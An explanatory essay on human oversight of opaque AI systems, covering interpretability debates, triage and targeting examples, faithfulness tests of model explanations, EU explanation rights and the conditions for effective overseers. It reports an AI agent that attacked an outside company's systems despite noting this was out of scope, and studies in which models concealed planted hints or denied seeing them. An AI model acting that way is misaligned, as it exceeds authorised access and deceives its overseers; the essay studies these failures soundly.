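# Human oversight of AI systems whose decisions cannot be fully explained: what organisations need to understand, challenge and answer for them

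## How organisations come to act on AI outputs they cannot explain

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system and intervening when its output, or the way people use it, threatens to cause harm. Hospitals, banks, welfare agencies and armed forces all use systems that need it. Software scores a loan applicant or flags a brain scan, and an employee acts on the result. Often neither that employee nor anyone else in the organisation can explain how the software reached it. An AI system is *opaque* when the people relying on it cannot fully explain how it turns inputs into outputs.

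Organisations accept AI outputs they cannot explain because the systems are fast and often good. *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), an essay on military AI by the law professor Scott Sullivan for the Lieber Institute, describes a belief among many AI researchers that the best-performing models tend to be the hardest to explain. An organisation that shares this belief will tend to buy the opaque model and assign a person to check it. Oversight then depends heavily on what that person is able to do.

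### From input to output

Suppose a hospital wants a number for every patient who arrives in its emergency department: the probability that the patient will need intensive care within a day. The hospital and its figures are invented. The simplest method is a formula that gives each measurement a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −6 + 0.03 × age + 0.02 × heart rate

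For a 60-year-old with a heart rate of 110, z is −2 and p is about 12%. Anyone can see that age added 1.8 to z and heart rate added 2.2, and a doctor who thinks the formula gives age too much weight can dispute the age coefficient of 0.03.

A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent advances in AI, puts layers of such sums between the measurements and the answer. Suppose the hospital records 40 measurements. Each of 200 units takes a weighted sum of all 40 and passes it through a simple function. A second layer of 200 units does the same to the outputs of the first, and a final unit turns the results into a probability. This network, tiny by current standards, has 48,601 adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and no person chooses any of them. Training software first sets them to random values. It then runs the records of past patients through the network, compares each output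 with what happened to the patient, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described the process in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as more like growing a system than designing its behaviour.

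AI systems produce labels and text in similar ways. They usually assign a label by comparing a score with a cut-off, so that everyone above 30%, for example, is labelled "urgent". A language model computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Anyone who holds the network's file can inspect all of it. The hospital could print all 48,601 parameters and redo the arithmetic for any patient by hand, but it would not find a reason in the printout. The parameters are not labelled, and a heart rate of 110 affects all 200 units of the first layer, with an influence that depends on the other 39 measurements.

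Researchers disagree about how far they can get past this. For years, one of the most discouraging findings was a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which are apparently unrelated. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread such cases. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function, and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the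 understood share of top models' workings below 0.01%. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's objection that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

These percentages are hard to compare, since naming a part is different from understanding a whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) offers a more telling measurement for an organisation. It tests 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep, at each step of a text, for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. So even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, a full account of one output from a large model would be an enormous list of interacting parts. Engineers could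 use such a list, but a nurse or a loan officer with a case to decide could not. Some engineers already find and remove the circuits behind certain biased outputs, as Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* describes.

### Three sources of opacity

Unreadable parameters are only one reason an organisation may be unable to explain an AI system's output. Sullivan's essay borrows from computer science a list of three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between the machine's computation and human reasoning. He expects all three in military systems.

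An Austrian case shows how secrecy can leave a credit decision unexplained. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment, bought from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, rated her credit standing too low. She asked how the firm had reached its assessment. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that an Austrian court found the firm had neither given her the meaningful information that EU data protection law requires nor adequately explained why it could not. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

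Of the reasons why an AI output cannot be explained, secrecy is the one an organisation can do most about. A buyer can make disclosure a condition of the contract or go to another supplier. Sullivan accepts that secrecy towards the public is legitimate for targeting systems, but an army can still give its own reviewers clearance to see the withheld information.

A system can be opaque to users who lack technical knowledge even when its designers understand it perfectly well. In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The crew steered by a touch-screen system which, in the mode they had selected, let other stations on the ship take over the steering unilaterally. Control shifted by accident from one station to another, and the crew became confused in the minutes before the crash. The software was conventional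 and contained no learned model. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer interested in who gets the blame, recounts that the Navy faulted the sailors, partly for knowing too little about their own systems, while the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design had made their errors more likely. An organisation can remove this kind of opacity too, but it has to pay for training, clearer screens and staff who know the system well enough to answer questions about it.

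The mismatch remains even when the vendor has disclosed everything and the staff understand all of it. For example, a tool might examine CT scans of the head, highlight suspect regions and give a probability of bleeding. A radiologist can say which shape on the scan worried her and why blood would look like that. The tool computes its probability through a vast number of small operations, and some of the patterns that drive the result may have no name in radiology. Barez and colleagues point out that networks can represent concepts people have no words for. Sullivan thinks this source poses the greatest challenge of the three, which seems right because neither contract clauses nor training courses address it.

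An organisation can sometimes avoid the mismatch by buying a different kind of model. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) reports the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's argument that models restricted to a few criteria are understandable and not necessarily less effective. He sees the obstacle as commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they can apply in their head. His argument conflicts with the belief that more explainable models perform worse, but each view may hold for different tasks. A hospital that wants a triage score from age, pulse and a few other readings has good reason to try a two-line formula first and then ask what a network adds. No such short list of rules exists for reading a CT scan, and a hospital that chooses a network has to accept the mismatch.

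### Recommending, acting and working alone

The consequences of opacity depend on what the system is allowed to do. The most limited arrangement, on paper, is the *decision-support system*, in which software scores, ranks or recommends, and a person must formally make the decision before anything happens. The CT tool works like this, and so does a targeting aid such as the US military's Maven when an officer must approve each strike.

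In a second arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. For example, adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates, and the driver takes over if it gets something wrong. An inattentive person no longer delays the action, which goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

An *agent* receives a goal and carries out a long series of steps towards it, choosing each one in light of the last. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark targeted an outside company's systems instead. Axios quotes a line from one agent's reasoning, which investigators read afterwards: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope." The agent carried on, giving the behaviour of its peers as the reason. The incident left so much evidence that the outside investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they themselves called often unreliable.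 *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) concedes that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of several interacting agents.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and companies usually describe these arrangements with a metaphor. A human is "in the loop" if the system acts only on that person's command, "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while someone supervises and can override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts with no human input. DiNapoli traces the phrase to a 1965 review of AI for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A 2024 White House framework forbids US agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

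DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to drop terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop", and two of his reasons apply well beyond the military. One is that the label depends on where the speaker draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it covers the whole task of driving, but on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. The problem is worse with AI agents, because it is unclear which of several hundred steps should count as the decision.

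The more important reason is that the labels show that a person is present but set no standard for what the person contributes. The US Army's C-RAM system detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires on them. A human operator certifies the target, which formally puts a human in the loop, but the time to do so is so short that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button. DiNapoli also cites a list by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price of nine purposes a human in the loop can serve. These include correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame and simply keeping a job in existence, and the same label covers all of them.

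His remaining complaints are that the metaphor draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system, and that it defines the human's place relative to the machine rather than the machine's relative to the human. The first is sound, and the *McCain* collision supports it. The second is more a point about how to talk about war. The labels are still modestly useful for telling an outsider whether the system waits for a person before it acts. Separate inquiry is needed to establish how much knowledge, time and authority that person has.

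### Who is who around a triage score

In the invented hospital example, the *developer* is the software company that trained the network on several years of emergency records and sells it. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use. It chose the product, decided that patients scoring above 30% would go straight to a doctor, and set the staffing for the desk where the score appears. The *operator* is the triage nurse who reads the score and assigns each patient a place in the queue.

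The hospital also has *overseers*, people assigned to monitor the system and intervene when needed. EU law requires this kind of human oversight for high-risk systems. One overseer, a senior emergency physician, reviews a sample of cases each week. Another, a clinical safety officer, checks whether the scores still match patients' outcomes. Gaube and colleagues stress that these are roles, not individuals, so a nurse who spots a wrong score, overrides it and reports the pattern is doing an overseer's work as well as an operator's. The *affected person* is the patient, who may not know that a score exists.

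One evening a woman of 58 comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. The network puts her risk at 4%, low enough to wait. The nurse thinks she looks unwell. The nurse is in the loop by every definition above, because the software recommends, she decides, and she can move the patient up. But she does not know whether the network does worse on women whose heart attacks begin without chest pain. The developer might know, if it tested for that, and the safety officer might see it in the figures some months from now. The nurse has perhaps three minutes, a full waiting room, and no idea whether anyone reads the reasons she types when she overrides a score. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do it. The hospital may have put her in that position without intending to.

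If she accepts the 4%, the record will show that a qualified human approved it. What needs to be in place around the person who approves an output for that approval to be worth something?

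## Explanation, and what can justify relying on an output without one

A nurse who doubts a 4% risk score will probably want an explanation, which can mean at least four different things. She may want to know how the network works in general, why it gave this patient 4%, or only whether scores like this usually turn out right. Or she may want evidence about the patient that does not come from the network, such as an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The table gives an invented answer of each kind.

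| What people ask for | An answer in the triage case | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| General workings | The network predicts intensive care within a day, from 40 measurements, and learned from several years of emergency records | The hospital when it buys the system, and the developer |
| Reason for this output | A normal heart rate and normal oxygen pulled this patient's score down | The patient who disputes the result, and engineers tracing a fault |
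| Track record | Of women over 50 who scored below 5%, one in 40 needed intensive care | The nurse and the clinical safety officer |
| Independent evidence | An ECG taken on arrival | Whoever makes the decision, and anyone who later investigates it |

With three minutes and a full waiting room, the nurse gains little from knowing how the system works in general. Its track record would help her a great deal, because it would show that a low score is weak reassurance for this kind of patient, and the ECG would help her even more. The patient needs information she can dispute, such as a heart rate that someone typed in wrongly, and she cannot dispute a statistic about other women.

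The philosopher Nathan Wood draws a similar distinction for armed forces in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He argues that explanations mostly serve the people who design systems and trace their faults, while those who use them in the field need to predict when they will work. He compares an opaque weapon to a combat assault dog, whose handler cannot read its mind but knows from long training together when it will behave and when it may not. The comparison holds only where people and systems train together for a long time. A nurse who rotates between departments and uses a system that the vendor updates every few months lacks that familiarity, so the hospital has to inform her of the system's track record in some other way.

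### The argument against acting on unexplained outputs

Many critics of military AI think that no track record could be enough. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who makes a grave decision must be able to state the factual grounds for it.
2. The output of an opaque system supplies no such grounds.
3. So a grave decision may not rest on that output.

The first premise has strong support in law. According to an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, the laws of war assume that an attacker can state the facts that led them to believe a target is a legitimate military objective. Sullivan's essay for the Lieber Institute explains that attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets, and that a commander can hardly verify one without knowing what information pointed to it. A US Navy handbook tells combatants to make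 an "honest determination", based on all the relevant facts available, of whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Outside war, a police officer must give evidence and reasoning to justify an arrest.

The premise also has a practical purpose. When the officer says "Trucks delivered rockets here on Tuesday", somebody else can check whether that is true. It would be hard to defend a rule that let people kill or imprison others without stating anything that could be proved wrong.

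The second premise is much more doubtful, because a person can have good reason to believe a conclusion without seeing its premises. Officers who approve AI-generated targets may be, as Responsible Statecraft writes, "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect", but that alone doesn't show that they lack good reason to believe it.

### Tested accuracy as a ground

The best-known reply comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs helped. Surgeons, by contrast, had a clear theory behind radical mastectomy, which was that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. If tested results can be a better guide than theories,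 a hospital that rejects the more accurate system because nobody can explain it may be letting patients die. Some defenders of opaque systems call this preference for explainable systems "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* disputes this, arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes and that designers should take this preference into account. That is a fair practical point, since an accurate tool does no good if doctors ignore it, but it leaves open whether the doctors' preference is wise.

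An unexplained output can be a ground for a decision. Suppose a hospital tests an AI tool that reads CT scans on 10,000 head scans, of which 500 show bleeding. The tool flags 450 of those 500, along with 475 of the 9,500 scans without bleeding, so 450 of the 925 flagged scans, or 49%, show bleeding. A doctor who knows nothing else about a scan should put the chance of bleeding at 5% before the tool runs and at 49% if the tool flags it. She can also say why: "In our tests, about half of the flagged scans showed bleeding." Other people can check that factual statement, and it justifies calling a radiologist at once, so the second premise is false as written.

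However, accuracy measured in one place may not hold in another. Suppose a second hospital buys the same tool but scans patients much more freely, so that only 1% of them are bleeding. If the tool distinguishes the two kinds of scan as well as before, it will flag 90 of 100 bleeds and 495 of 9,900 clear scans, and only 15% of its flags will be right. If an older scanner also lowers the share of bleeds the tool catches to 70% and doubles its false alarms to 10%, the figure falls below 7%. Nothing on the screen would look different, so a doctor who repeated the earlier test result, that about half of the flags are right, would be badly wrong.

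A model that predicts one thing accurately can also mislead when it is used to answer a different question. Researchers found that a neural network trained to predict death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. The rating matched the records, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have discharged patients who needed that treatment to survive.

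Critics of opaque systems take the asthma case as proof that doctors must be able to read the model. Defenders reply that the model correctly ranked patients by their risk of dying under current care, and that the error was using the ranking to answer a different question. The defenders seem right about the source of the error. But a hospital can only test for problems it has thought of, and a readable model lets a doctor see the strange result for asthma and recognise that it is misleading. Knowing how a model generally works therefore still matters to an organisation that relies on its track record, because it helps the organisation decide what to test.

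The reply from medicine therefore holds only under certain conditions. *Validation* means testing, before and during use, whether a system performs as expected for its intended use. It can give an organisation *grounds for reliance*, meaning evidence that makes it reasonable to act on an output, if the tests cover the same question, the same kind of case and roughly the same equipment.

For some decisions even excellent validation is not enough, partly because testing needs a correct answer to compare with the output. A later scan or operation usually shows whether a patient was bleeding. In war, the rule of proportionality requires a commander to weigh expected harm to civilians against expected military advantage, and no later observation shows what the right balance was. Sullivan quotes Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. Where there is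 no correct answer to test against, a system cannot build a track record, so the second premise is true after all.

The other reason is that some decisions require facts about one person. If 90% of the people with a certain pattern of phone calls belong to an armed group, that is a good reason to look more closely at someone with the pattern. But the figure gives no information about what he himself has done, and an officer who could offer only that figure would struggle to meet the standard that Sullivan describes for an arrest, let alone for a strike. In such cases, it is sensible to use an opaque output to direct a search for evidence that is sufficient without it.

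### How software explains an output after the fact

Vendors often offer to make up for a missing explanation by adding reasons to the output. Software generates these reasons after the output in two main ways, neither of which puts the actual computation into words.

One way is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the credit for the result. LIME and SHAP are two common methods. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as simple models that learn to predict how the complex model behaves on cases close to the one being explained. For the 58-year-old woman in the emergency department, such a method would make perhaps a thousand copies of her record with small changes, such as a slower pulse in one and a higher age in another. It would run the network on every copy and then fit a plain weighted sum, like the two-line triage formula,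 to the results. The screen would show the inputs with the largest weights, here normal oxygen, which lowered the risk, and age, which raised it a little.

Those weights describe the sum, which only approximates the network. Suppose the network treats jaw pain as harmless in most patients but as alarming in women who also feel sick. A weighted sum cannot represent an effect that depends on a combination of inputs, so it spreads the effect over several inputs or loses it. The list the nurse sees would leave out the most important fact, which is that these inputs matter in combination.

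With images, the software usually produces a heatmap, which colours the regions that mattered most. Wood retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a system examined a photograph of a dog. One heatmap marked the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky, and another, which looked much the same, marked the evidence that it was a transverse flute. A heatmap can therefore show a doctor where a system found its evidence without showing what the system took that evidence to be.

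The other way is to have a language model write out its reasons. It generates them like any other text, and no step checks them against the computation that produced the answer. Many recent models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the answer. This passage can affect the answer, since the model uses its earlier words as input when it continues, but other influences can also affect the answer without appearing in the passage.

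Researchers call an explanation *plausible* to the degree that it convinces a reader, and *faithful* to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. A nurse can tell from reading an explanation whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

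### Measuring faithfulness

Nobody can read a model's computation and compare it with the model's explanation, so experimenters change the input and see how the output changes. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model judges the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and explains its verdict. The experimenter then inserts the word "secretly" and asks again. If the verdict changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

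In the best-known experiments of this kind, researchers plant a hint. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without help, then gets the same question with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If it switches to C, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

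Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was a false claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

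These rates depend heavily on method, so no single percentage can be treated as a property of the model an organisation is buying. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate to 82.6%. By every count, though, a substantial share of the explanations left out something that had changed the answer.

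The answers shown to users often reveal less than the models' hidden reasoning. Using a rougher count of keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) investigates. Some models even denied seeing a hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) quotes one that had used a hint as saying, "I don't see any hints in this question". A buyer who wants to audit a system's reasoning should therefore ask for the full chain of thought, because the summary on the operator's screen may leave out important parts of it.

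Planted hints are artificial, and hospitals worry more about ordinary cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six older or smaller models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Across all the questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

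That figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. If three findings each point to a heart attack, a doctor who considered all three should still make the same diagnosis with one removed. The results fit this objection, since cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), and less often on easy questions. The objection doesn't explain as easily why pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time when the concepts they cited overlapped by only about 9%. A hospital that uses a second model to confirm the first may therefore get the same diagnosis for different stated reasons.

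Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested a claim that can be checked without a theory of faithfulness. Small open models chose between several short profiles and named a fact that a rejected profile lacked. About 32% of these specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact. Where the fact was missing, adding it moved one group of models towards the rejected profile more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. This effect did not appear in a second group.

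The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They showed other models a system's verdict on one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them guess its verdict on a similar patient, once with the system's explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

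gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers guess right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, their wrong guesses fall from 30% to 21%, which counts as a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations that other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same answer. So the explanations contain information about how a model decides.

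The explanations also mislead. In 5 to 15% of cases, and about 7% for the leading models, the explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, given a dilemma about a car, chose to drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated principle was to avoid taking active measures, but when the experimenters swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle.

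Researchers have not agreed on how to combine such results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because each test relies on different assumptions. Even so, it is fairly clear that a generated explanation is useful to an organisation as a lead, and that it adds little to the grounds for a decision until somebody has checked the things it names, such as a heart rate or a date. Finding out whether people who read explanations catch more errors requires separate experiments on operators.

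### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation whatever the state of the research. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the phone-contract case, the EU Court of Justice required an account of what the firm "actually applied" to the customer's data. Even a detailed account of every step does not satisfy the right to an explanation. The court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Commentary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, describes the outcome as a genuine right to an explanation, which serves the customer's right to give her view and contest the decision.

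The ruling is less demanding for firms with opaque models than it first appears. A firm that cannot interpret its network can still rerun it with one entry changed and tell the customer, for example, "With two more years at your current address, you would have passed." The customer can use this explanation, perhaps to show that the firm has her address history wrong. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude an explanation that is merely plausible. If a firm uses a language model to write its letters to rejected customers, the firm would be wise to test each stated reason with such a rerun before sending the letter.

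Companies may object that an explanation would expose trade secrets. The court ruled that a company must then hand the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The data protection provision at issue in that case concerns automated decisions. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* goes further and covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so the right to an explanation still applies when a human makes the final decision. It applies to most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, provided that the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's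 role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* stresses that the duty falls on the deployer, not the company that built the model. A bank therefore cannot simply refer a rejected applicant to its software supplier.

It is less certain when the right takes practical effect. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for the listed systems to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The official text on EUR-Lex postpones only three sections of the Act's third chapter, none of which contains Article 86, so on a plain reading people can already use the right. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that the right applies to no systems until December 2027.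 The amended Act also largely exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly. Courts will probably have to settle both points.

Neither right guarantees that a decision was good. A person can receive a clear, honest and complete account of how a system used her data even when the data is wrong.

### A silent scan reader and a fluent target file

Breast screening shows that an organisation can make extensive use of AI outputs without an explanation for them. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston has run each of its roughly 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through a deep learning model and given the result to the radiologist, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* reports that a system from Google and Imperial College London did better in a trial than a single doctor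 and about as well as a pair of doctors, although nobody could readily say what patterns it had found.

Suppose a hospital installs such a reader and first tests it on 20,000 of its own past mammograms, for which it knows who turned out to have cancer. It breaks down the results by age, breast density and type of scanner, and repeats the test after every software update. The tool later flags a scan on which the radiologist sees nothing suspicious.

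The hospital has good grounds to call the woman back for more images, because it knows how often such flags are right in its own patients, and a needless second visit would take a few hours and cause her some worry. The flag does not give it grounds to operate. A biopsy comes first, and the pathologist can examine the tissue without knowing that the software exists. The hospital uses the unexplained output only to choose who gets a closer look, and relies on independent evidence for the irreversible decision to operate.

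Suppose an officer's software recommends a building as a target and gives a good explanation. According to the on-screen text, the building is a weapons store. It stands inside a military compound and has a single guarded gate, and trucks unload there at night. Each statement links to an image or a report. The officer can state the factual grounds for the strike, so the critics' first premise appears to be satisfied.

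The newest image in the file is seven years old. Since then the army next door has built a wall between the building and the compound and opened a new gate onto the street, and a clinic has moved in. The explanation may still be perfectly faithful, in that deleting the pictures of the trucks would change the recommendation, as the text implies. Tests of faithfulness check the link between the data and the output, so they would not reveal that the data are out of date. The software's track record would not reveal this either if its testers used recent files.

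The officer would have seen the problem in seconds if each piece of evidence had carried a date, and one new photograph from a source outside the database would have settled it. Both measures take little effort compared with research on neural networks. But someone must be responsible for requesting the photograph and have the authority to hold the strike until it arrives.

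## Who counts as an overseer, and what the role requires

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has named the people, trained them and given them a place in its procedures. An officer who orders a new photograph and holds a strike until it arrives is overseeing the targeting software only if the army has given her that job. Similarly, a hospital can't count on anyone to catch bad scores unless it has made that someone's job.

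Several people usually share oversight, because no single person can see everything that might go wrong. They monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm, and intervene by correcting an output, halting the process or having the system retrained. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

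Some familiar activities fall short of this definition. A radiologist who looks at the areas a CT tool flags is using the tool. She oversees it when she considers that a flag may be wrong and can act on her doubt. An auditor who reads last year's logs and writes a report is monitoring the tool, but he cannot intervene unless the hospital has to act on the report. A manager who signs a weekly form stating that a human reviewed every output neither monitors the tool nor intervenes.

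Researchers disagree about what oversight includes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) excludes tracking a system's general performance and making engineering decisions, while Gaube and colleagues include both. The wider definition seems more useful for opaque systems, because many of their errors become visible only when somebody looks at hundreds of cases together.

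### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it, she knows enough to choose that action, she can carry it out, and she wants to. Sterz and colleagues call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the task. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Oversight fails when the overseer only appears to have a choice, as with a stop button that doesn't work. For example, a hospital's software might use a flag to move another patient down the queue. If a radiologist then marks the flag as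 wrong but this only corrects the record, the other patient stays in the lower position.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about a situation to act well in it. The radiologist needs to know what the tool is for, when it tends to fail, what she can do about a failure and what effect that would have, but she does not have to understand the network. Suppose the tool performs badly on scans blurred by a patient's movement. She will miss the problem if the screen shows no warning, if the warning is a small grey icon that she never notices, or if she sees the icon but thinks it concerns only how the image looks. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate failures of availability, detection and interpretation, and each needs a different fix.

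*Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The person has a working stop button and can see every vehicle clearly, but still misses the one that is about to crash. Despite what the term suggests, the fault here lies with whoever designed the job, not the person doing it.

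*Fitting intentions* are the motives that the role calls for. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use overrides to push down applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly. More ordinary conflicts also weaken oversight. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also watch for unfair scores may find that the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand to avoid the paperwork.

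Overseers who intend to check carefully can also lose motivation when the work is dull or seems hopeless. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They viewed more selective approaches more favourably, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking there for points it had wrongly awarded. The workshops were small, and they recorded what participants thought of each approach rather than how many errors it caught. Even so, the findings give deployers good reason to tell overseers where the AI is weak.

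Sterz and colleagues sum up their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions", because philosophers commonly treat power, knowledge and self-control as the conditions for holding someone responsible. An overseer who lacks one of these is therefore ineffective and, in that respect, not morally responsible for the failure. People in the role seem to feel this too. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

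The equation is too strong in one respect, because meeting the four conditions doesn't guarantee that harm will fall. An alert, well-informed and well-meaning overseer can still miss errors that leave no visible trace. The conditions are still useful because an organisation can check them before anyone gets hurt, whereas evidence of reduced harm may take months to collect.

### Handover, error detection and joint performance

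Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm, which they present as increasingly demanding. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If a server crash takes the CT tool offline, the radiologist reads the scan unaided. Many air traffic control organisations keep basic backup systems with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. Handover works only if the person knows what is happening at that moment and can still do the task, and people who leave a task to AI for years get little practice at it. The ranking suits radiology, but a driver with two seconds to take the wheel arguably has a harder job than someone checking scans at a desk.

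*Error detection* means noticing that an output is wrong and deciding whether to override it. The system may give no sign of trouble, so the overseer has to find the error herself. *Synergy*, the most ambitious aim, means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. To achieve this, she must also not override correct outputs.

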